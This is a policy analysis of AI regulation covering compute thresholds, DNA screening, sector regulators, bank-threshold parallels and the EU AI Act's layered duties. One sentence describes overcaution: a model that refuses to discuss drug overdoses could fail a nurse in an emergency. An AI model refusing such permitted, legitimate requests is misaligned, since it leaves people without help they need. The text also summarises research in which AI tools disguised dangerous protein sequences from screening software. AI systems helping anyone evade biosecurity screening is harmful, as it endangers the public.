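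If the compute threshold were low enough to cover narrow biological tools, a regulator would have to oversee many small developers instead of a few large companies. These tools need roughly one-hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories can afford.

Later models have given the doubters more evidence. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters. It was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which by the usual formula took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 22 times the old threshold. As a precaution, its developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, and the model performed poorly on them as a result. A regulator could not have learned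 of this precaution from the compute figure.

Later that year, researchers at the institute and Stanford University used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete, working viruses that infect bacteria. The predecessor had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters, which implies roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations, an eighth of the threshold. These viruses do not infect people, and two models are far too few to establish a scaling law. Still, they show that a threshold of 10^23 operations could miss a model that can help design working viruses while covering one whose developers had already reduced the danger.

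The executive order, since revoked, had also backed the screening of DNA orders, a safeguard that applies when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. Most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works the same way whether the design came from a huge model, a small one or a textbook.

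American screening rules have relied on conditions attached to federal funding. A White House framework of April 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but privately funded buyers could still use companies that don't. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

AI can weaken screening too. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of more than 70 dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. The team tried to change the sequence, which the software checks, while keeping each protein's shape and probably its function. The software's makers then patched it, but it still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been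 harmful.

Screening seems the better main defense against misuse of narrow biological tools, because it doesn't depend on finding every small developer. It does little against a general-purpose model that coaches someone through growing a pathogen they already have. Compute thresholds and capability tests are better suited to that risk. Capability tests can also support screening. If they show that a new model can disguise dangerous sequences, screening companies need to know before the model is widely available.

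### Leaving it to the sector regulators

Some governments have preferred to avoid model-level rules. In a March 2023 white paper, the British government proposed that existing regulators apply five principles within their own fields, without a new AI regulator or a general AI statute. The principles were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. AI in medical devices would fall to the medicines regulator, AI in lending to the financial regulator, and AI that processes personal information to the data protection regulator.

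Sector rules can reach harms that depend on where a model is used. The same model can be harmless in a spelling checker and dangerous in an intensive care unit, and a medical regulator understands that difference better than a new AI agency would. Sector regulators already have inspectors, legal powers and experience with the firms. They can act without first settling what counts as AI or how to count training compute, and small companies deal with one regulator they already know. For hiring, credit and most medical harms, a compute threshold seems to add little.

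The objection is that no regulator is then responsible for risks from general-purpose models. Suppose a model can help a novice make a pathogen. The medicines regulator has no medical device to examine, the financial regulator has no bank, and the data protection regulator may find no misuse of personal data. None of them has a clear reason to test the model before release or to check how well its developer protects the parameters from theft. Similarly, when many products share a fault, each regulator sees a few incidents in its own field and may think they are isolated.

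The British government came to accept much of this. In February 2024 it acknowledged that highly capable general-purpose systems can cut across regulators' remits, and that every country would eventually need legislation. The government elected that July promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill to impose them by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models, relying on companies' voluntary cooperation rather than legal powers.

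Supporters of the sector approach could answer that one regulator should be responsible for general-purpose risks. That regulator would still need a first filter to decide which of the many new models to examine.

### What the sector regulator needs to know

A medical reviewer can learn almost nothing from a training compute figure about whether a device misreads scans from older patients. Other facts about the model would help. Hall Render lists what the FDA thinks a master file could contain, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its supported uses, its known failures and its results on medical tests for each patient group. With those results, a reviewer could see which groups the device maker should test most carefully.

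The file could also describe the model's safety guardrails, which are meant to prevent misuse but can cause problems in a clinic. For example, a model that refuses to discuss drug overdoses could fail a nurse who needs to know what dose of a drug is toxic in an emergency. The device maker can test for such refusals, but may not know that the developer has changed the policy behind them.

Notice of changes may be the most important item, because the developer has to keep providing it after the product is approved. A device maker needs to know which version of the model it is using and when the developer will replace it, so that it can repeat its original tests on the new version and compare the scores. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. A bank that buys a language model needs the same notice, but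 the 2026 guidance offers no equivalent of the master file.

Master files would be voluntary, and a developer that earns little from hospitals may not submit one. A compute threshold could help, because developers of models above it may already have to test them and document the results. The law could require those developers to share the relevant parts with sector regulators. The extra work would be modest if one set of documents served several regulators. For models below the threshold, regulators would still depend on voluntary files, contracts and the product maker's own tests.

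Information also has to flow in the other direction. If a hospital finds that an update has made its tool invent laboratory results, the device maker can report the failure to the FDA. The model's developer needs that report too, and so do bank supervisors if banks use the same version to read loan applications.

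## How does stacking filters change coverage and burden?

Adding a second trigger can reduce or increase the number of models that regulators have to examine, depending on how lawmakers combine the two. When triggers are in series, a model must meet the first before the second applies, as when a compute threshold decides which models undergo a capability test. When they are in parallel, any one trigger is enough, so a law could send a model to testing either because of its training compute or because its developer spends heavily on research.

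Adding a cost condition to a compute threshold can only narrow a law's coverage if the two are joined with "and", but can only widen it if they are joined with "or". Senate Bill 1047 used "and", so its cost condition could only remove models from the bill's scope.

### How errors combine in series

Doctors have long used tests in series, most notably for HIV. They describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of infected people it catches, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Sensitivity corresponds to coverage. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on diagnosing tropical diseases, gives the formulas for two tests, A and B, in series:

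combined sensitivity = sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B

combined specificity = specificity of A + (1 − specificity of A) × specificity of B

Suppose test A detects 80% of infected people and clears 97% of healthy ones, while test B detects 90% and clears 95%. If their errors are unrelated and a person must test positive on both to count as infected, the two tests together detect only 72% of infected people but clear 99.85% of healthy ones. Testing in series removes almost all false alarms, but each step misses some true cases.

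For this reason doctors usually run the more sensitive test first and keep the more specific one, which may be slow or expensive, for people who test positive. The second test can clear people the first flagged by mistake, but it can't catch those the first missed, because they never take it. The same reasoning supports setting a compute threshold low enough to catch nearly every dangerous model, provided the duties at that stage are light, as the matching principle requires.

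### An invented example

Suppose developers release 1,020 models, 20 of which pose the danger a law is meant to address. A compute threshold flags 16 of the 20, along with 30 harmless models. Evaluators test those 46 and recognize a dangerous model 90% of the time, so on average they find 14.4 of the 20, or 72%. Even perfect testing would find only 16, because the threshold misses the other four.

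Suppose a parallel trigger is added that recovers two of the four missed dangerous models and brings in 40 more harmless ones. Evaluators then have 88 models to test, 18 of them dangerous. On average they find 16.2 of the dangerous models, or 15.3 if the trigger recovers only one missed model.

The table adds the option of testing everything. It also assumes that evaluators wrongly judge 5% of harmless models to be dangerous.

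| Design | Models evaluated | Dangerous models found | Share of the 20 | Harmless models judged dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter, then evaluation | 46 | 14.4 | 72% | 1.5 |
| Parallel trigger that recovers two | 88 | 16.2 | 81% | 3.5 |
| Parallel trigger that recovers one | 87 | 15.3 | 76.5% | 3.5 |
| Evaluation of every model | 1,020 | 18 | 90% | 50 |

With the compute filter alone, evaluators test about three models for each dangerous one they find. Adding the better parallel trigger takes 42 more tests to find another 1.8 dangerous models, or about 23 tests for each. Testing all the remaining models takes another 932 tests to find another 1.8, or more than 500 tests for each. Testing every model also produces 50 false alarms and 18 correct findings, because harmless models are so much more common than dangerous ones.

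Whether 42 extra tests are worth 1.8 extra finds depends on how bad a single miss would be, and people disagree about that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that groups may differ in how far they tolerate unnecessary audits and missed dangers. For example, a start-up that has to pay for a pointless evaluation and a health ministry worried about a pandemic could accept every number in the table and still want different designs.

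### Triggers that fail differently

The parallel trigger could be equally good on its own in both versions of the example, catching ten of the 20 dangerous models. If its errors are independent of the compute threshold's, it should catch about half of each group, or eight of the 16 models that the threshold flagged and two of the four that it missed. If both triggers tend to miss the same models, the parallel trigger might catch nine of the 16 and only one of the four.

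A veterinary paper, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, gives a formula for parallel tests that allows for this overlap:

combined sensitivity = 1 − [(1 − sensitivity of A) × (1 − sensitivity of B) + covariance]

The covariance measures how much more often the two triggers catch or miss the same models than they would by chance. With sensitivities of 80% and 50% and no covariance, the triggers together catch 90% of the dangerous models, or 18 of 20. A covariance of 0.05 reduces that to 85%, or 17. The evaluation then catches 90% of the dangerous models that the triggers caught, which gives the 81% and 76.5% in the table.

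A trigger that catches few dangerous models by itself can therefore be the best one to add. If it caught only the four of the 20 dangerous models that the compute threshold missed, all 20 would reach the evaluators, who would find 18.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives an example from COVID-19 testing. A PCR test detects the virus itself, while an antibody test detects the body's response, which can take weeks to develop. By then the virus may be gone and the PCR test may be negative. Depending on when a person is tested, each test can therefore catch infections that the other misses. The paper notes that test makers typically don't report how their products' errors are related. AI regulators have even less to work with, because they have no list of dangerous models from which to calculate the covariance between their filters' errors. They have to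 reason from why a compute threshold would miss a dangerous model.

A model below the threshold might be dangerous because its developer distilled it from a larger one, improved it heavily after pre-training, or lets it use a lot of compute at inference. A trigger based on the cost of the training run would also miss almost all of these models, since cost rises with compute. One based on research spending would be more likely to catch a small model from a large company, but would probably miss one from an efficient start-up. One based on user numbers would catch a popular small model from any company, but only after release. A trigger based on credible reports from outside researchers would miss models for a different reason, which is that nobody had examined them.

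Dependence can also affect the evaluation stage. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when two tests are positively dependent, the later one is less sensitive among cases that the earlier one missed. Evaluators might be good at examining large models but fail to reproduce the special tools or long inference that make a small one dangerous. If they had only a 50% chance of recognizing each of the two recovered models, the parallel design would find an average of 15.4 dangerous models, or 77%, with the same 88 evaluations.

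### Why sector rules stay out of the sum

The 20 dangerous models in the example share one kind of risk, such as helping someone make a pathogen. Suppose the same country also has a rule against biased hiring software, and 200 of the 1,020 models end up in such software. The rule might prevent much discrimination, but the number of dangerous models found would stay at 14.4. Adding the hiring rule's successes to that number would make coverage of the most severe risk look better than it is. A regulator should measure the hiring rule against the number of biased hiring systems.

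A company bears the burden of every rule that applies to it, so a developer with a model in both groups has two sets of paperwork, whichever harms the rules address.

Some sector safeguards address the same harm without finding dangerous models. DNA screening, for example, may stop someone from using a dangerous model that the evaluators missed. Its effect belongs in the estimate of remaining harm, which comes after the count of models found.

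### Screening contaminants and online platforms

The US Environmental Protection Agency screens contaminants with filters in series, which Heim and Koessler cite as a precedent for compute thresholds. The comparison supports running a simple check before a more demanding one, but it gives less support to any particular compute figure. Toxicologists can expose animals and plants to different concentrations and see where damage begins, while nobody has a comparable curve linking training compute to harm.

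The threshold for extra duties under the EU's Digital Services Act is 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated three more services (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT had declared 159.1 million EU users of its search function, and *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit declared 57.2 million and Roblox 46.6 million. Roblox is less than 4% above the threshold, and a rival 4% below it would not face the extra duties.

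For ChatGPT's search function, those duties include risk assessments, risk-reduction measures, independent audits and access to data, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine see the designation as evidence that the law can reach services that did not exist when legislators drafted it. A threshold based on users applies regardless of the technology behind a service. But the stricter tier came nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, though the Commission had treated it as an online search engine with general obligations since 2024. A compute threshold, by contrast, can apply before a model has any users.

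The two laws can both apply to the same company, one because of the compute behind its models and the other because of the audience for its product. They would be poor substitutes for each other. A compute threshold could miss a small model that may spread falsehoods to a huge audience, and an audience threshold could miss a very capable model that has no audience but may still be worth stealing.

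A numerical threshold also leaves less room for interpretation than vaguer wording. The EU's privacy law requires an impact assessment when an organization processes personal data "on a large scale". Heim and Koessler note that member states had to specify what that meant and chose different thresholds, most based on how many people's data was involved.

### Moving the line for American banks

American bank regulation has developed size thresholds further than AI law has, and regulators have already seen the results of raising one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and further duties on those with more than $50 billion. Banks above the higher threshold faced additional stress tests, had to hold assets they could sell quickly in a crisis, and had to write "living wills" explaining how regulators could wind them up. In 2018 Congress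 raised the $50 billion threshold to $100 billion and gave the Federal Reserve more freedom to adjust the rules above it, as the Richmond Fed explains.

Fortune (2023) reported that banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets no longer had to hold enough cash to cover 30 days of withdrawals and underwent stress tests less often. Silicon Valley Bank was in that group when it collapsed in March 2023. By mid-May, three of the roughly 20 banks of that size had failed, according to Senate testimony by the legal historian Peter Conti-Brown (2023).

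Reviews disagree about how far the 2018 change was to blame. A review by the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's own management first, but also found that the new approach had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to the review as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The Federal Reserve's inspector general was more critical of the supervisors. The law firm Davis Polk notes that his office blamed the looser rules for weaker supervision only in the period when the bank held between $50 billion and $100 billion, the range that the higher threshold had released from stricter rules.

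Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, has since said that much of Silicon Valley Bank's risk built up before it reached $100 billion, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors have stepped-up vigilance since SVB*. If a government raised a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, it would likewise stop looking closely at the models in between, including any about to become the basis for more dangerous ones.

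The case also shows the importance of enforcement, which the invented example leaves out. When it failed, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had found many of the problems but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. An 81% detection rate would likewise achieve little if no one acted on the models that evaluators found.

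The Federal Reserve plans to move the thresholds again, letting banks grow larger before tougher standards apply, according to Berry (2026) in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. It is also developing a proposal to adjust the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years, EconoTimes reports in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Michelle Bowman, who leads the Fed's bank supervision, argues that without such adjustments, economic growth pushes banks over a threshold even when their relative size and risk have not changed.

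Compute thresholds face the same problem, but it develops much faster. One analyst, quoted by Banking Dive, estimated that indexing the $100 billion threshold to economic growth since 2018 would raise it to about $140 billion or $150 billion. Heim and Koessler found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, it would grow about 1,000-fold in five years. Bowman's argument is also weaker for AI. A bank may matter less to the financial system as other banks grow, but a model that can help make a pathogen does not become safer when larger models are built.

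### Staying just below the line

Companies can respond to a threshold by changing their size, or the size they report. Economists look for this by plotting the number of firms at each size. If crossing the threshold is costly, firms should bunch just below it and be scarce just above.

After Dodd-Frank, some American banks kept their assets just below the law's regulatory thresholds. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, found unusually many banks just below $10 billion and $50 billion. They found no such pattern before the law, or at round numbers with no legal meaning such as $20 billion and $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers can't explain it.

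Their study then used the bunching to estimate the cost of the rules. A bank just over the line will shrink if the rules cost more than the business it gives up, but a bank far above the line would have to give up too much. More bunching therefore suggests that banks expect the rules to cost more. By this method, the rules that began at $10 billion cost the equivalent of 0.41% of annual profits, and those at $50 billion another 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that comes to $4.16 million a year, or roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. This is substantial, but much less than banks' own estimates.

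When regulators changed the size thresholds for banks, the clustering of banks just below them moved too. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) used quarterly data from 2016 to 2023 to compare the years before and after regulators implemented the new thresholds. Under the old rules, about 75% of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion fell below the $50 billion threshold. After that threshold was removed, the share dropped, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. A new cluster appeared at around $90 billion, just under the new threshold, and a fainter one appeared below $250 billion.

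The difference between the two new clusters can help people design layers. A bank that reaches $100 billion faces new kinds of duties, including stress tests run by its supervisors, while one that reaches $250 billion mostly faces stricter versions of duties it already has. Smaller increases in duties seem to give companies less reason to stop growing. The thresholds also did not stop all growth. Five banks crossed $100 billion under the new rules, compared with four before, though these numbers are too small to tell whether the rules made a difference.

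When firms stay below a threshold to avoid a rule, they can hurt the people the rule is meant to help. In 1995, American regulators introduced a lighter test of community lending for banks with less than $250 million in assets. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) compared banks near that line with other banks before and after the change. Those near the line slowed their growth and rejected more loan applications in poorer areas, and other banks did not make up the difference. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), which is critical of such thresholds, argues that they also encourage mergers and give firms a reason to lobby over where they are set.

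Many French labor laws begin to apply at 50 employees, and official data show a spike of firms with 49. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these laws cost. IPP (2022), a French policy institute, gives that estimate as 3.4% of GDP, or €92 billion in 2019. But the spike comes from the sizes that employers declare in tax documents. When *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* rebuilt firm sizes from the social security records of individual workers, the spike was no longer visible. Many firms had apparently under-reported their size, with little risk of a serious penalty, rather than stayed small. Estimates that treat the whole spike as lost growth are therefore probably too high.

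A company that plans a run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations can get below the European threshold by dropping 5% of its training tokens. It would probably notice little difference in the model, though a large cut would make the model less capable. If the developers of three of the 16 dangerous models above the threshold in the example trimmed their runs this way, evaluators would see only 13 and find 11.7 on average, or 58.5% of all 20 dangerous models. A parallel trigger based on each company's total research spending would still catch those three, since a slightly shorter run barely changes the total.

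Developers can misreport their training compute because their estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%. A developer whose true total was 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9 × 10^24 and appear to have made an honest mistake. Cloud companies' billing records could expose the false report, much as social security records did in France.

It may be hard to tell from statistics whether developers are stopping just short of a threshold. The Cleveland Fed did not analyze the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were near it. There are also few companies training models close to 10^25 or 10^26 operations, so a regulator who suspects that a developer has stopped just below the line will have to examine the records of that training run.

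## How does the EU AI Act combine the layers?

The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules that operate side by side. One covers general-purpose models, and training compute largely determines which of its rules apply. The other covers AI systems, the applications people use, and its requirements depend on what each system is for. Both sets use the terms "provider" and "deployer", which appear in the current text of the Act as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops a model or system and markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it can be different companies, with duties at both levels.

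### Duties on every general-purpose model

The lowest layer covers all general-purpose models on the EU market. The Act defines them by the range of tasks they can do, which is hard to check, so the Commission uses compute as a guide here too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The figure is only an indication, so a model above it may fall outside the rules if it does one narrow task, and a versatile model below it may still be covered.

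Qwen3-8B, at about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, is therefore well inside this layer but far below the next one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that smaller variants a developer makes from a larger general-purpose model also count as general-purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that want to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

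The documentation that a provider prepares for other companies is compulsory, unlike the FDA's proposed master file. The provider must explain the model's abilities and limits and keep the documentation up to date. The Commission's list of contents includes the model's intended tasks and technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its data. The list doesn't include test results for each patient group, which a medical reviewer would probably want most.

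Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the parameters and don't charge for the model. The exemption ends when a model enters the next layer, so the provider of an open model that crosses 10^25 operations must meet the basic documentation duties as well as the new ones.

### The presumption at 10^25

Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which the Commission takes to mean abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act then classifies the model as having "systemic risk". *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes the definition of systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on the model. The impact can come from the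 model's reach or from its effects on, for instance, public health, security or fundamental rights.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers will usually know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial (red-team) testing. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

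In the EU, crossing the compute threshold therefore triggers more than a duty to notify the regulator. Heim and Koessler's matching principle would allow most of these duties if the developer could drop them once tests showed the model was safe enough. The nearest equivalent in the Act is the right to contest the presumption.

### Rebuttal and designation

A provider can argue in its notification that its model exceeds the threshold but "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The argument has to be about the model itself, for example that it is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so filing a weak challenge doesn't delay them.

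The timing makes a strong challenge difficult, though, because a provider that gives notice before training has finished can only forecast the model's capabilities. The best evidence comes from testing the finished model, which is one of the duties the provider wants to avoid.

The Commission also interprets "high impact" by comparing each model with the most advanced ones. As those improve, the provider of an older model can more easily argue that it no longer matches them, even though it is as capable of harm as when it was released. Whether the Commission would accept this argument depends on how it weighs the comparison against the model's potential for harm.

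The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of compute. The European Commission also mentions the model's number of users, its scalability, its access to tools, and evaluations of its capabilities. A model's reach counts as high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

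Designation works alongside the compute threshold and can catch a small model that is unusually capable or popular. It can do this because it considers factors such as the number of business users, which has little to do with training compute. But the Commission or the panel has to notice a model that nobody was required to report, whereas the threshold works because developers report themselves. Article 52 lets a provider request a reassessment six months after designation, but only with new reasons.

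The Commission's FAQ describes the procedures for rebuttal and designation but gives no actual case of either. Outsiders would also have trouble counting rebuttals. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model whose provider made a successful rebuttal would not be on it.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. Either of them can extend that period by another three months. Article 51, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces, mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. The Commission had not used this power by late July 2026.

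### Capability tiers in the Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how a provider can meet the Act's duties for models. A provider that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and most of these are covered because of their compute. Once a model is covered, its tested abilities matter more than its compute. For each systemic risk, the provider defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

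For biology, a provider might define the first tier as the ability to give a novice useful help with a known pathogen, and the second as the ability to help an expert design a new one. It states in advance what safeguards each tier requires. It then tests the model, compares the results with the tiers, allows a margin for error and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must not release the model until it has reduced the risk. Two models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can therefore end up with very different safeguards.

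This is close to the sequence Heim and Koessler proposed. The main difference is that each company sets its own capability thresholds under the Code. It also judges its own results, though it has to give its reasoning for both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The Code also requires a provider to divide responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four tasks to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the system works. The people who do this need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without this division, the team that wants to launch a model could also decide that it has not reached a dangerous tier.

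### When another company modifies the model

Many companies retrain general-purpose models for their own use. If each of them became the provider of a new model, thousands of small firms would have to meet obligations meant for large developers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

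The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into training the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses one-third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

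The one-third test keeps the burden down, since hardly any ordinary customer could afford a modification that large. It is less convincing as a measure of danger, because fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training and might use less than a millionth of the original compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines that contain it don't bind the courts, so the Commission might treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. But the Commission presents the figure as the test in its FAQ, and a company planning a small modification would reasonably rely on that.

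### Rules that do not depend on compute

The Act bans some uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025.

The ninth ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and addresses the abuse images that a compute threshold can't reach. It covers systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added the ban. A company breaks it by marketing a system for making such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

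High-risk systems are legal but must meet stricter requirements. A system can be high-risk because of its use or its role in a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit and marking exams. Annex I lists the product laws, which cover medical devices, lifts and toys, among other products. Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is the product or one of its safety components and the product law requires an outside assessment.

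The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, give users clear instructions, allow for human oversight, and make sure the system is accurate and secure. If a provider concludes that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, it can leave this layer by documenting its reasoning and registering the system. It doesn't need the authorities' agreement, although they can ask to see the assessment. By contrast, a model provider that wants to leave the systemic-risk layer has to persuade the Commission first.

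Transparency duties apply to many ordinary systems. Since August 2, 2026, people generally have a right to know when they are dealing with a chatbot. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) notes that banks have to disclose this to their customers. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial. For systems already on the market, that duty began on December 2.

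The Act combines with product-safety laws in two ways. For medical devices, the Act and the product law apply together, and one assessment covers both. For aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and aviation law is meant to incorporate its requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery from the first group to the second. For products still in the first group, the Commission has until August 2, 2027, to specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because a product law already provides equal protection.

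### A hospital triage tool

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer puts a model on the EU market in early 2026. A small firm trains the model further on hospital notes and sells a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A public hospital buys the tool.

The model's training compute is three times the threshold. The developer notifies the Commission, doesn't contest the presumption and follows the Code. It tests whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and chooses safeguards based on the results. These tests don't measure whether the model can tell a heart attack from indigestion.

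The firm's extra training uses 100 million tokens, which takes about 1.5 × 10^20 operations. The firm would need more than 60,000 times as much compute to become the provider of a new model. The developer therefore remains responsible for the model, and the firm becomes the provider of the triage system.

None of the nine bans covers ordinary triage, but the tool is high-risk on both grounds. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The tool is also a medical device that needs an outside assessment, because doctors use its output to decide on treatment. When both grounds apply, the Omnibus requires the provider to follow the product law's procedure, so the firm goes through a single medical-device assessment that will also cover the Act's requirements.

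| Who owes it | What they owe | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Notice, risk reduction, incident reports | AI Office | August 2025 |
| Developer | Documentation on the model | The firm | August 2025 |
| Developer and firm | A written agreement on information and technical access | Each other | December 2027 |
| Firm | Proof that the tool meets medical-device law | Outside assessor | Already applies |
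| Firm | Proof that the tool meets the Act's high-risk requirements | Outside assessor and national authority | December 2027 |
| Firm | A clear sign that patients are dealing with AI, if they use the tool directly | Patients | August 2026 |
| Hospital | Human oversight and use according to the instructions | National authority | December 2027 |
| Hospital | An assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights | National authority | December 2027 |

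The December 2027 dates come from the rules for listed uses. The rules for regulated products start in August 2028, and the Act sets no separate date for a tool in both groups, so the firm would be wise to plan for December 2027.

Suppose the developer updates the model and the tool starts to underrate chest pain in women. The hospital tells the firm, which reports any deaths under medical-device law. For medical devices, the Act itself requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, which could include a pattern of worse care for women. If the model contributed to a serious incident, the developer must report it to the AI Office.

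The firm may also discover that the developer's documentation was out of date. Since July 31, 2026, it has been able to complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It has to identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give its reasons, with evidence if possible. A small firm may hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace. The written agreement will give it a second source of leverage, because the Omnibus allows fines for breaking that duty.

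If the developer had used only 3 × 10^24 operations, it would not have to do the systemic-risk work unless the Commission designated the model. The hospital's and the firm's duties would not change. If that smaller model were also open-source, the developer would no longer owe the firm the Article 53 documentation. It would still have to make a written agreement with the firm, because open-source general-purpose models are not exempt from that duty, though it is unclear how a developer could agree terms with every firm that downloads its model.

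The duties would shift more if the hospital used a general chatbot for triage without the firm. Giving the chatbot this high-risk purpose would make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's supplier would have to help with documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the supplier's terms included such a statement, the hospital could have to prove the system's safety alone.

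### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the article on fines did not, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. In the first year, the AI Office offered to work with companies that had signed the Code and to assume good faith if they did not fully comply.

That period ended on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began.

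Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. If the firm in the example had chosen an older model with the same training compute, the model's developer would still have most of a year before it had to provide documentation to anyone.

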